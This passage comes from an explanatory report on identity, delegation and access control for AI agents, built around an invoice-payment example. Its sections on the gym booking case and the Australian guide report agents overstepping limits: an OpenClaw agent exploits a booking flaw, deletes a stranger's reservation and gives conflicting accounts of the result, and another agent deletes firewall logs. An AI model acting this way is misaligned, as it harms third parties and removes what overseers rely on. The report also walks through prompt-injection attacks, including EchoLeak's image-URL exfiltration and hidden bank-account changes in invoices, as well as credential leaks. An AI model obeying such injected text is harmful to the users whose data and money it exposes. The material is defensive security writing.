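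1. Ana signs in and gives the agent the invoice. The company's authorisation server, which issues tokens, creates one that identifies Ana.
2. The agent obtains a separate token that proves its own identity.
3. The agent sends both tokens to the authorisation server and asks for permission to create a payment at the payment service.
4. The server checks the tokens and its own rules on whether this agent may do this for Ana. If so, it issues a new token for that service only.
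5. The agent sends the new token to the payment service with its request.
6. The payment service checks the signature, the expiry time, the intended recipient and the permission. It then makes the payment and logs both names.

The new token might contain the following:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-authorisation-server",
  "aud": "payment-service",
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" },
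  "scope": "payments:create",
  "iat": 1796464800,
  "exp": 1796465100
}
```

The first two lines name the issuer and the service that may accept the token. The "sub" (subject) line names the person whose authority the agent is using, and the "act" (actor) line names the agent. The last two numbers are the times of issue and expiry in seconds, here 10:00 and 10:05 on 5 December 2026. Without the "act" line, the token would let the agent impersonate Ana, and the log would show only her name, as it would if the agent had used her password. The standard allows both forms, so a company has to require the "act" line.

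OpenAI suggests that the server first create a token for the task, tied to the user and the running agent. The agent would then exchange this token for narrower credentials as it needs them, so the company could refuse a request before the agent has any credential for the service.

The example token permits payments but contains no invoice number, amount or bank account, though newer extensions can include such details. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026), a paper from Huawei, adds that a token's contents cannot change after the server issues it. If Ana cancels the job at 10:01, a payment service that checks only the token will accept it for another four minutes.

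### Proving which program is running

In step 2, the agent has to prove its own identity. The simplest way is to use a stored password or an API key, which is a long secret string that a service accepts from whoever presents it. NIST notes that people often leave such keys unprotected in settings files and logs.

Agents may also reveal the credentials they hold. SC Media's *Phishing the agent* describes tests by Okta, a company that sells identity software. One agent, asked to fill in a form for an invented business, entered every credential it had, including passwords and a GitHub token, into a visible field. Another refused to send a token in a chat but then posted a screenshot that showed it. A third handed over a token and only afterwards advised the researchers to revoke it. Okta profits from the conclusion that agents need identity controls, but the conclusion is sound because an agent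 cannot reveal a secret it never receives.

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, replaces the stored secret with a check on the running program, which engineers call a workload. SPIRE is software that implements it:

1. An administrator registers the properties that identify the invoice agent, such as its program file and the machines that may run it.
2. When the agent starts, its harness asks the SPIRE software on the same machine for an identity. It does not need a password.
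3. SPIRE asks the operating system about the program that made the request and compares the answer with the registered properties.
4. If they match, the program receives a short-lived certificate or token with the agent's name. SPIRE renews it while the program keeps running.

The harness can keep these credentials out of the model's context. Otsuka and colleagues rate this kind of authentication as the most mature part of agent identity, but stress that it proves which program is running, not what the program will do next. For example, an invoice agent that has read a malicious email still receives the same certificate.

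Short credential lifetimes limit the damage from theft. If a thief copies a credential at a random moment, it has half its lifetime left on average. That is two and a half minutes for a five-minute token and six months for a one-year API key. But a thief who controls the agent's machine can keep requesting new tokens as the agent would.

Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. A method called Demonstrating Proof of Possession ties a token to a private key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. The program signs each request with the key, and the service checks the signature.

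### Registering, revoking and retiring an agent

Someone has to enter an agent in a register before it receives any credential. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, propose a registration record containing the agent's organisation, the responsible person or role, its software identity, permitted tools, risk class, public key and version history. They work for ChainIT, which sells a system of this kind, but the list would suit any product. The record identifies the agent, and a separate grant sets out what it may do, for whom and until when. They note that an agent can produce a valid signature after the person who authorised it has lost that authority, so a service must check the current state of the grant as well as the signature.

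Every agent also needs an owner who still works at the company. If the owner leaves and nobody takes over, the agent keeps paying invoices and nobody reviews its permissions. The company could assign ownership to a post, such as head of accounts payable, and suspend the agent if that post becomes vacant.

In an emergency, the company has to both stop the agent's task and revoke its credentials. OpenAI points out that stopping a task may leave its tokens valid at other services, and that revoking a credential does not stop work already under way. If the invoice agent has queued 40 payments, revoking its identity prevents it from adding another, but somebody still has to find and cancel the 40 already in the queue.

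Retiring an agent takes longer than deleting its program, because an administrator also has to remove the agent's registration, revoke its remaining tokens and close its accounts at every outside service. SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across many systems, can automate part of this. The company should keep the agent's logs and never reuse its name. If a new agent had the same name, investigators could attribute the old agent's actions to it.

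### When is it still the same agent?

Suppose the company moves the invoice agent to a newer model on Monday, rewrites its instructions on Tuesday and connects a new tool on Wednesday. The account is still called invoice-agent and the payment log shows the same actor throughout, even though most of what determines the agent's behaviour has changed since Sunday.

OpenAI treats an agent's identity as a combination of parts instead of a single credential. For the invoice agent, they could be as follows:

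| Part | Example | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Software components | Model version, instructions version 14, five tools | When the company or a supplier updates something |
| Run-time instance | The third of eight copies now running | When the program restarts |
| Task | Check and pay invoice 1187 for Ana | With each job |
| Session | Ana's conversation with the agent this morning | When she starts a new one |

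Others tie an agent's identity to one of these parts. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, ties it to one running instance. The eight copies would then be eight agents. This helps an investigator identify which copy read a malicious email, but it is less helpful to an auditor who wants to know how the invoice agent performed over a year.

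Whether the agent is "the same" therefore depends on why someone is asking. For ownership, it is the same agent all week, and the same manager is accountable for it. But by Monday evening it counts as a different agent for testing purposes, because 300 clean tests of the old model are weak evidence about the new one. A log that includes all four parts lets people answer either question later.

OpenAI recommends a new security review when an agent gains tools, data access or autonomy. A new model or new instructions should also prompt new tests, even if the agent's permissions stay the same.

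### Chains of agents

The invoice agent may pass parts of its work to other agents. Suppose it asks a vendor agent to confirm the supplier's details, and the vendor agent asks a lookup agent to fetch the bank account number. Authority should never widen along such a chain, and should usually narrow at each step:

| Principal | Authority for this job |
|---|---|
| Ana | Read all supplier records and pay any supplier up to €10,000 |
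| Invoice agent | Read this supplier's record and pay invoice 1187, up to €4,200 |
| Vendor agent | Read this supplier's record |
| Lookup agent | Read the account number in that record |

If A₀ is the set of actions open to Ana and A₁, A₂ and A₃ are those open to the three agents for this job, the rule is:

A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ A₃

Without this rule, an agent could get around its own limits by passing a job to an agent with more authority. The authorisation server can enforce the rule by refusing any exchange that would grant more authority than the incoming token allows.

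Token exchange can record the chain by placing one actor inside another:

```json
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "lookup-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "vendor-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the one making the request. Under the standard, services should base access decisions on the token's main contents and this current actor, and treat the earlier actors as information only. A supplier database that follows the standard can therefore log that the vendor agent took part, but should not refuse the request for that reason.

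This makes it hard to revoke a middle link. Suppose the company learns at 10:01 that someone has tampered with the vendor agent, and revokes that agent's identity. The vendor agent can no longer get new tokens. But the lookup agent already has a token that is valid until 10:05, and its own identity has not been revoked. A database that checks only the token's signature and expiry time will keep accepting it until then.

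The database could check every token with the authorisation server before accepting it. This works only if the server has recorded which token came from which, and it makes every service depend on one server. Ibrahim and Li propose keeping delegations in a live graph of relationships instead. A service would allow a request only if the graph still connected Ana to the lookup agent, so removing the vendor agent would break the connection at once. Neither method withdraws information that agents have already shared. If the vendor agent gave the invoice agent a false account number at 10:00, somebody still has to find that number and stop the payment.

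### Why a common format for chains matters

A company that runs all its own agents can choose any format for these records. When the chain includes another organisation's agent, such as one that a supplier uses to answer billing questions, the two companies may record delegation differently. If they do, the receiving service may drop the earlier actors, and neither log will show the whole chain.

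Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, explain that the existing standard permits nested actors but has no common rules for preserving, extending or validating the chain. They propose six versions, which differ in how much of the chain each service can see and how strongly it can verify it. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, addresses the related lack of a consistent way to represent who acts for whom across several types of token. Security is another reason for common rules. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* warns that the individual steps have no integrity protection of their own, so a recorded chain may not be genuine.

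These proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the IETF and that expire after six months unless renewed. The June version of the proposal by Prasad and colleagues expires on 17 December 2026, and the April version of McGuinness's had an expiry date of 1 November. No common chain format is a standard yet.

A broader draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), applies existing identity standards to agents. It is also further along, as an IETF working group on workload identity adopted it in September and replaced it with its own version. Adoption means the group has agreed to develop the text, which can still change a great deal before it becomes a standard.

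The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools, uses OAuth for authorisation, which its June 2025 specification makes optional. A tool server that uses it may accept only tokens issued for that server and must not forward them to another service. The server therefore needs a new token to call another service, and that request identifies Ana only if the new token includes her name. Otsuka and colleagues classify identity as outside the protocol's scope by design. A company that adopts MCP therefore still has to decide how to register its agents and record their chains.

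### What NIST has done since February

In their concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked the public many of these questions, including whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task, and what counts as strong authentication for an agent. They also asked how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action, and how an organisation can tie an action back to the human who approved it. The proposed project covers agents inside organisations and at first leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources. It would therefore help with the invoice agent and its internal chain, but not with an unknown supplier's agent that contacts the invoice agent.

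NIST accepted comments until 2 April and received more than 600 responses, according to the description of a November conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In *Back to the Future*, which draws on those comments, NIST argued that early users of agents were repeating old mistakes such as shared logins, long-lived keys and excessive permissions. It also warned against asking people to approve too many requests, because they start to click "allow" without reading. In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

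In October, Harold Booth and three co-authors published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, each agent should have its own accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should step in when the stakes rise. Its permissions should not depend on what it decides to try, and its actions should be recorded where it cannot alter them.

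NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. It has given organisations a set of aims but no tested design to copy yet. It plans demonstrations, then a practice guide with working examples built from commercial products. Its project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now has a summary of the comments and a request for feedback with no fixed deadline. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term a September executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.)

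### Another non-human identity, or a new category?

Organisations already manage large numbers of non-human identities for backup programs, websites and other software. Specialists disagree about whether agents belong in the same category. TechTarget's *Identity security for AI agents* reports on a survey of 400 security leaders by Omdia, a research company in the same group. A slight majority of the identity leaders considered agents a distinct category. Todd Thiemann, the Omdia analyst who wrote the article, argues that other non-human identities mostly produce the same result from the same input and typically cannot make decisions, whereas agents may produce different results and take whatever steps they need, within some guardrails, to achieve their goals.

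The March version of the IETF draft treated an agent as a workload like any other, so that existing standards would apply, according to a commentary on the website TapPass. NIST also wants to build on existing standards. Otsuka and colleagues, however, argue that identity systems designed for people cannot simply be extended to agents, and that more engineering alone will not close the gaps.

A slight majority in an opinion survey does not settle whether agents need a new category, and Omdia's analysts have business relationships with technology vendors, who could sell products for one. The case for the existing category is strongest for credentials, because a SPIFFE certificate works as well for the invoice agent as for a backup program and can be revoked in the same way.

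The differences appear once the program has its credential. A backup program does the same job every night for the same owner, so its name is a good guide to what it will do. The invoice agent works for different people on different tasks, and changing its instructions can alter its behaviour without altering its permissions. Its register entry and logs therefore need extra details, such as the delegating user, the task and the model version.

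Adding those details to the existing register is better than building a separate one for agents. Omdia's respondents reported being involved in 22 agent projects or deployments, each with many agents, and a second register would be another list for them to keep accurate. It would also have to cover the ordinary software that agents call, since a chain of delegation can pass through both agents and software.

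### The theft of Drift's tokens

In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to copy data from hundreds of accounts at Salesforce, where many businesses keep their customer records. The tokens came from Drift, a chat agent that the software company Salesloft provided for other companies' websites. Customers had connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts. The attackers searched the copied data for more passwords and keys. They took the tokens from the systems behind Drift, so they did not have to trick the chat agent itself.

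Drift already had its own identity at Salesforce. This did not prevent the theft, but it let Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's tokens without locking out the customers' employees. More detailed logs would have helped the victims work out what the attackers had copied.

Short-lived access tokens alone would probably have helped little, because the attackers had also stolen refresh tokens, the longer-lived credentials that OAuth programs often hold to get new access tokens. Tying the tokens to a private key would have been more effective, if the attackers could not steal or use the key. SPIFFE could have protected connections between Drift's own programs, but Salesforce would still have accepted a stolen bearer token.

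A simpler control protected at least one customer. Okta reported that the attackers tried a stolen token against its Salesforce account and failed because the account accepted connections only from approved network addresses. Narrower permissions would have reduced the losses elsewhere, since a chat agent that books sales meetings rarely needs to read every support case. Customers that had stopped using Drift could also have prevented attackers from using its token by revoking it.

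## How can access be limited when an agent's actions cannot be predicted?

Narrower permissions would have reduced the losses from the Drift theft, but someone first has to work out which permissions a program needs. This is fairly easy for a chat agent that books sales meetings and harder for the invoice agent, which chooses its own steps and may choose different ones because of a stranger's email.

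### The confused deputy

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a fault in a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder, where it kept usage statistics. Customers could name a file for its debugging output, and when one of them named the billing file, which was in the same folder, the compiler overwrote the billing records. The customer did not have permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

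Hardy called this the confused deputy problem, in which a program is tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority.

Prompt injection recreates the problem. The invoice agent can make the company's bank send money, which a supplier cannot do. If a hidden line in the email with invoice 1187 gives a new bank account for the supplier and the agent accepts it, the agent uses its own valid authority to send the money to that account.

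Hardy proposed tying each permission to the request it serves. The customer would give the compiler a permission, known as a capability, for one particular output file, and the compiler would use only that permission to write the debugging output. This is difficult to do with a language model because Ana's request and the supplier's email are in the same context, and the model's output does not show which of them led to it. Filters that look for injected text stop many known attacks, but attackers who adapt their wording usually get past them. A company therefore has to limit what a misled agent can do.

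The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from allied countries, describes a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in its workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made the changes. In another example, an employee exploits an agent by asking it to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, even though the employee's do not.

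### Why a role is too broad

The invoice agent's permissions could follow its role, as a clerk's do, but different invoices require different things.

| Job | Permissions needed |
|---|---|
| Routine invoice | Read the invoice, order and vendor record; pay the account on file |
| Disputed invoice | Read the invoice, order and contract; email the supplier |
| New supplier | Read the application; create a vendor record |

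A role that covers every possible plan gives the agent all of these permissions all the time. A hidden instruction in a routine invoice could then make the agent create a false vendor record, although processing a routine invoice never requires a new vendor record. Such a role violates least privilege even if the agent needs every permission at some point in the month.

Listing permitted actions more carefully helps only up to a point, because agents can come up with actions nobody listed. Ibrahim and Li consider it more practical to limit the resources an agent can reach, for example by letting it edit proposals but not budgets. A company could also fix the order of the agent's steps. Kim and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which more flexible agents give attackers more openings, but an agent with fixed steps loses much of its advantage over a conventional program.

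### Why one check is not enough

Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about reusing earlier checks also applies to agents. The Australian guide describes a customer-support agent that receives broad access at start-up and keeps relying on those early access decisions after an attacker takes over one of its components.

Even a fresh check of each request can miss what other agents have done. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that is allowed to buy one item and delegates the purchase to two others. Each buys one item, so together they exceed the original limit. In the same way, two copies of the invoice agent could each pay invoice 1187. To prevent this, the payment service has to check that the invoice is still unpaid and reserve it for one copy in one indivisible step.

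Retries cause a similar problem. If a payment request times out, the payment may or may not have gone through. Ordinary programs repeat the request with the same identifier, so the service can recognise the duplicate. But an agent may retry a €4,200 payment as two payments of €2,100, neither of which would match the original request. The payment service should therefore apply the limit to the total paid on each invoice, whatever identifiers the requests carry.

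### Permissions for one task

The company can give the agent temporary permissions for each job instead of a standing role. When Ana assigns invoice 1187, ordinary software could look up the purchase order and allow the agent to read that invoice and the supplier's record, and to pay up to €4,200 to the account on file before the end of the day. The agent would not be allowed to create vendor records while working on this invoice.

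The software must derive the grant from sources the company trusts. If a model wrote the grant after reading the supplier's email, the supplier could influence the agent's permissions.

The permissions also depend on how the agent plans to do the job. The agent could compare the invoice with the order on the company's own computers, or send both to an outside analysis service. If both plans work equally well, an agent that picks the outside service needs a permission to disclose data that the job itself did not require. Zhou and Zhang therefore argue that least privilege begins with choosing the plan. If Π is the set of plans that would do the job well enough, A(π) the permissions that plan π needs and G the permissions already granted, the agent should look for:

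π ∈ Π such that A(π) ⊆ G

If no such plan exists, the agent can request a specific extra permission. It may also need to gather information before it can plan, so the company could first grant limited read access and decide on payment rights later.

A good grant can lose detail before it reaches the service that enforces it. The example token for invoice 1187 names no bank account, so a payment service that relied only on the token could validate it correctly and still send the money to the wrong account.

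### Checks on every tool call

The harness can check each tool call before running it. For payments, the rule might be:

```text
allow pay(invoice, account, amount) only if
    invoice is the one assigned for this job
    account matches the vendor database
    amount matches the purchase order
    invoice is unpaid
```

Because this is ordinary code, no wording in an email can make it skip the comparison. It would block the payment to the changed account even if the model treated the supplier's message as genuine.

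The agent might bypass the rule in two steps by changing the account in the vendor database and then paying it. Each call could pass its own check, so the harness also has to check the order of calls. A company could block payments to any account that the same agent has changed, or hold them until an employee has phoned the supplier.

These checks depend on an accurate description of what each tool does. A currency-conversion tool might start sending invoice details to another company after an update, while its name and inputs stay the same. Zhou and Zhang propose "effect contracts", which list the data a tool may access, where it may send that data and what it may change. The company using the tool would have to review the contract whenever the tool's behaviour changed.

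Free text is harder to check. A rule can confirm that an email is going to the right supplier, but it cannot easily detect whether the message reveals another supplier's prices.

### Isolating the run-time environment

Checks on tool calls cannot stop an agent that can bypass the tools. For example, an agent allowed to run commands on its machine could open its own internet connection and send a contract to a stranger without calling the email tool.

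The company can prevent this by running the agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment enforced by the operating system or a separate virtual machine. The invoice agent's sandbox would contain the files for the current job and allow connections only to the mail, vendor and payment services. Some newer systems confine the tool servers or inspect a browsing agent's web requests, which catches actions the harness cannot detect.

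Isolation does not prevent misuse of the connections that remain open. The agent must be able to reach the payment service to do its job, and a forged payment goes through the same connection as a legitimate one.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control enforces rules on where labelled data may go and what it may influence. It can cover free text because the rules depend on the text's source rather than its content.

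*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft. Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a list of people who may read it. Labels combine as they do for a trained model, so one untrusted part makes the whole result untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read a contract and Ben, Carla and Dev may read a vendor record, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

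Before a tool call, FIDES can apply two rules:

- **Trusted action:** the choice of tool and its inputs must come from trusted data.
- **Permitted flow:** everyone who will receive the data must be allowed to read it. If R is the set of recipients and S the set of permitted readers, then R ⊆ S.

On its own, the trusted-action rule would have the same drawback as Biba's low-water mark policy, because an ordinary agent could not pay anyone after reading a supplier's email. FIDES and CaMeL, another system from 2025, avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions.

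### How CaMeL handles an invoice

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, building on the programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models. A privileged model plans the work but never receives untrusted content, and a quarantined model with no tools reads that content.

If Ana asks CaMeL to pay invoice 1187 provided it matches the order, the process could run as follows:

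1. The privileged model reads Ana's request and writes a short program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. When the program needs a fact from the invoice, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value such as the total.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and permitted readers.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the company's policy.

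The program might look like this:

```python
order = get_order(1187)
invoice = read_invoice(1187)
total = ask_quarantined_model(invoice, "total due")

if total == order.total:
    pay(order.supplier_account, order.total)
```

A hidden instruction in the invoice could make the quarantined model return a false total, but it could not add a line to the program, because the privileged model wrote the program before anyone opened the invoice.

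The tags protect against an attack that needs no hidden instruction. Suppose the privileged model had carelessly written a program that takes the account number from the invoice. A forger would then only need to put a false number on the invoice. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that separating the models protects the plan, while the tags protect the data that passes through it. Here the tag would show that the account number came from the invoice, and the policy would block the payment.

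An attacker who changes the total cannot affect which account the program pays, but can still affect whether it pays or stops. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, calls this branch steering.

### How FIDES decides as it goes

CaMeL's planner writes its program in advance, whereas FIDES chooses one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can then pass the variable to another tool without reading the text.

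When the planner's next step depends on content withheld from it, FIDES can ask an isolated model a question about that content and restrict the answer to a fixed format, such as yes or no. For example, the planner may need to know whether an email disputes an invoice. A yes-or-no answer cannot contain a hidden instruction, so the company's policy may let the planner act on the answer.

Zhou and Zhang point out that even a single "yes" may be enough to release confidential data if the question is whether somebody has approved the release. The invoice agent should not rely on a supplier's email to learn whether Ana's manager has approved a payment, however tightly the software restricts the answer. The approval has to come from someone with the authority to give it.

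### What the guarantees cover

If the labels and policies are correct, FIDES guarantees that the agent will not copy secret data directly to someone who may not read it. This guarantee, called explicit secrecy, holds even if an attacker completely controls what the models write. It does not cover what an outsider can infer from the agent's choices. If the agent emails a supplier only when the company's bank balance is high, the supplier learns something about the balance just by receiving an email.

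A stronger guarantee, noninterference, requires that changing a secret not change anything an outsider can observe. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive because it would essentially stop an agent from sending anything out after reading a secret.

CaMeL has no comparable proof, and Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found two leaks in it. One involves a program that sets a flag to "rich" and changes it only if the bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the flag stays unchanged and CaMeL never labels it as secret, although it now reveals that the balance is high. The other leak occurs because CaMeL retries after an error. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and twenty such facts are enough to identify any whole number up to about a million. Both leaks require a particular kind of program, which an outsider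 would probably struggle to bring about because the privileged model does not read the outsider's text.

Garby and colleagues built an alternative and gave a computer-checked proof that it satisfies a form of noninterference. The proof allows for exceptions that a program declares explicitly, and it still depends on people labeling the sources correctly.

### How many tasks agents still complete

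Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the test suite that CAISI used for its hijacking experiments. With OpenAI's GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With the checks on, none succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES. The table shows how many tasks the agents completed when not under attack.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
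|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |
| Average of the four | 84% | 42% | 50% |

FIDES recovered only part of the performance lost to the checks. Its lead over the ordinary agent with the same checks grew from about 8 percentage points to 16 with OpenAI's o1, a stronger model that used the variables more reliably. The labels also relied on knowledge of the attacks that no company will have in advance, because the researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one attack in the test suite used it.

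Even a better model cannot complete a task that the policy forbids. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on 16 banking tasks, three times each with each of two newer models. Turning on the policy checks reduced the number of completed runs from 32 to 18 out of 48 with one model, and from 34 to 18 with the other.

The paper's own agent, Randori, completed 36 of 48 runs with its controls on and GPT-5.2 as the model. It does better partly because its programs can endorse a value, which means explicitly marking it as trusted even though it came from an untrusted source. With another model, Qwen3.7-plus, Randori completed 36 runs with endorsement and 30 without it.

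Endorsement also explains Randori's only failures, two out of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. CaMeL's developers had encountered the same case and excluded it from the attacks their system is meant to stop. Information-flow control cannot distinguish a genuine payment instruction from a forged one if the user has told the agent to follow the document. The invoice agent should therefore be told to pay only invoices that match the company's records.

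Separating the planner from untrusted text provides much of the protection. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool or file that the plan for the user's task never used. But the separation can fail if the request is broad enough. When a user asked CaMeL to follow a file's instructions precisely, its planner wrote a loop that could run any tool named in the file. An attack succeeded this way when the policy checks were off.

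### What would have stopped EchoLeak

In June 2025 the company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider steal data by sending an email, even if the recipient never opened it. When the recipient later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot retrieved the email along with confidential documents. Hidden instructions in the email made Copilot put confidential text into the web address of an image in its reply. When the recipient's browser tried to load the image, it sent the address, including the confidential text, to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers and said it knew of no affected customers.

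The attack depended on untrusted text influencing Copilot's reply and confidential text leaving the company in a web address. Labels could have blocked either step. The trusted-action rule would have prevented Copilot from adding an outside image because of something in a stranger's email. The permitted-flow rule would have prevented it from putting confidential text into an address sent to a stranger's server, even if the user had asked for the image.

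However, FIDES as tested might not have applied these rules. Costa and colleagues treated replies to the user as harmless and checked only tool calls, although they note that a system can check replies too. EchoLeak shows why a system should do so, because a browser that loads images automatically can send information from a reply to anyone who runs a server.

### Asking a person

When a policy blocks an action, the agent can ask a person to approve it. A person may notice things that no rule covers, such as a supplier who suddenly writes in a different style. For this reason, the Australian guide recommends human approval for actions that are costly or hard to reverse, and says that the system's designers, not the agent, must decide when to require it.

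Having a person approve every action is expensive and probably ineffective. Reviewing 10,000 invoices a month at one minute each would take about 167 hours, roughly one employee's full-time work. If only one in a thousand is wrong, the employee has little reason to keep reading closely.

Costa and colleagues warn of "confirmation fatigue" but give no measurements of it in people who supervise agents. The best-known evidence on a similar problem is a 2012 study by Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues, which found that only 17% of the Android users they studied paid attention to permissions when installing an app. People may take more care with a company's money, but the result gives little reason to trust routine approval clicks.

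The company could instead ask for approval only when a supplier's bank details change. If this happened 50 times a month and each check took ten minutes, including a call to a known phone number, the checks would take just over eight hours a month. Zhou and Zhang suggest letting one approval cover several related tool calls, as long as they stay within what the person agreed to. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), the agent knows the policies and looks for a plan that needs fewer approvals.

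The approver must also see the facts needed to judge the action. A request to pay a supplier €4,200 looks routine unless it shows that the account was first seen that morning. Ordinary software should produce this description from the actual tool call, because a misled agent may write a misleading summary.

### The gym waiting list

An agent can exceed what is allowed even when no attacker is involved. In August 2026, Australian media reported that a man named Andrew had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on Anthropic's Claude, to book gym classes. The agent found a way to book them much further ahead than the gym allowed.

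Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether he could move up. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person at the top of the list. It then told Andrew that it could not put them back. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* reports that Andrew took first place, but Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* quotes a message in which the agent said he had moved only from fourth to third.

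Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) calls this Australia's first known autonomous AI hack. But the agent did not need to steal a password, because the system accepted its requests. The website displayed a booking limit that the underlying software did not enforce. Nothing stopped the agent's actions, but neither the gym nor the other customer had agreed to them.

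In a notice the next day, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) linked the case to specification gaming, in which a system achieves its stated goal in a way that conflicts with what the user wanted. Bruce Schneier recalls in *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that he had long used similar invented cases in talks about "AI genies".

### Can an access rule express intent?

Engadget asks whether Andrew should have told the agent to book a class without hacking anything or removing anyone from a waiting list. Nobody gives a human assistant instructions like that, and any list of prohibitions would be incomplete.

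A list of permissions works better. If Andrew's agent had been allowed only to create one booking in his name, within the dates shown on the website, it could not have cancelled a stranger's reservation, even if nobody had foreseen the missing check in the gym's software. A general rule against changing other people's records would also have protected the person on the waiting list. But because the gym's system did not enforce these rules, software on Andrew's side would have had to, and it would have needed to distinguish web requests that created a booking from those that cancelled one.

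Rules like these describe facts that software can check, such as who owns a booking or where an account number came from. They leave out much of what people mean by a request. An agent limited to one booking could still choose a class that clashes with Andrew's work. The agent that renewed a document-signing subscription broke no payment rule, but nobody had asked for a new contract. A company can add a rule against new contracts after noticing the problem, but it cannot write down every preference in advance.

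Access rules can therefore firmly limit the consequences of a misunderstanding, but they don't guarantee that the agent understood. The company can set tight limits on payments and other actions that are hard to undo, and give the agent more freedom to draft emails that Ana will read before they go out.

Zhou and Zhang argue that evaluations of these limits should count the unauthorised effects that remain possible as well as those that testers observe. Suppose the invoice agent makes 300 correct payments in a test, with a credential that would also have let it pay any other account. Testers would observe no violations. To find the unused permission, they have to list what the agent's credentials and tools allowed and compare it with what the company approved.

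## How should an organisation assess and accept the risk?

A list of what the invoice agent's credentials allow shows what could go wrong. Somebody then has to decide whether the company can accept those risks. Organisations usually rate each risk for likelihood and impact before deciding, but with AI agents the likelihood is often a guess.

### The usual score

*MATRA* (2026) applies the usual method to OpenClaw, the agent in the gym case. An analyst lists the objectives an attacker must achieve, which for the invoice agent might be getting text into the model's input and then getting money out of the company. The analyst gives each objective the likelihood of its easiest route. The whole attack gets the likelihood of its hardest objective, because it fails if any objective fails. A table then combines likelihood and impact into a rating from very low to very high.

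*CENTRY* (2026) uses numbers instead of ratings. It defines risk as the expected harm over a stated period, so an analyst multiplies the harm of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the choice of period matters a great deal. If each invoice has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a serious leak, and the agent handles 120,000 invoices a year, the chance of at least one such leak in a year is about 11%.

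### A worked example

After 300 clean tests, the 3/n bound still allows a failure rate of 1%, or 100 of the agent's 10,000 invoices a month. Suppose the company lets the agent pay up to €5,000 without approval:

expected monthly loss ≤ 10,000 × 0.01 × €5,000 = €500,000

Lowering the cap to €1,000 cuts this to €100,000. The actual loss would probably be much smaller, since many invoices are well below the cap and the company would recover some of the money. The drawback of the lower cap is that a person would have to approve invoice 1187, which is for €4,200.

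The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The test invoices resembled the real ones, and neither the agent nor the invoices have changed since.
- The true failure rate is within the 95% bound.
- A failure costs no more than the payment itself.
- The agent cannot split a large payment to stay under the cap.
- Approvers catch every bad payment above the cap.

Even if all of these hold, the result applies only to ordinary invoices, not to those chosen by an attacker. Suppose a criminal finds wording that succeeds 80% of the time and sends 500 forged invoices for €4,999 each. The expected loss is about €2 million, four times the supposed maximum. A €1,000 cap would make each forgery less profitable, but the criminal could send more of them.

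### Poisoning has no base rate

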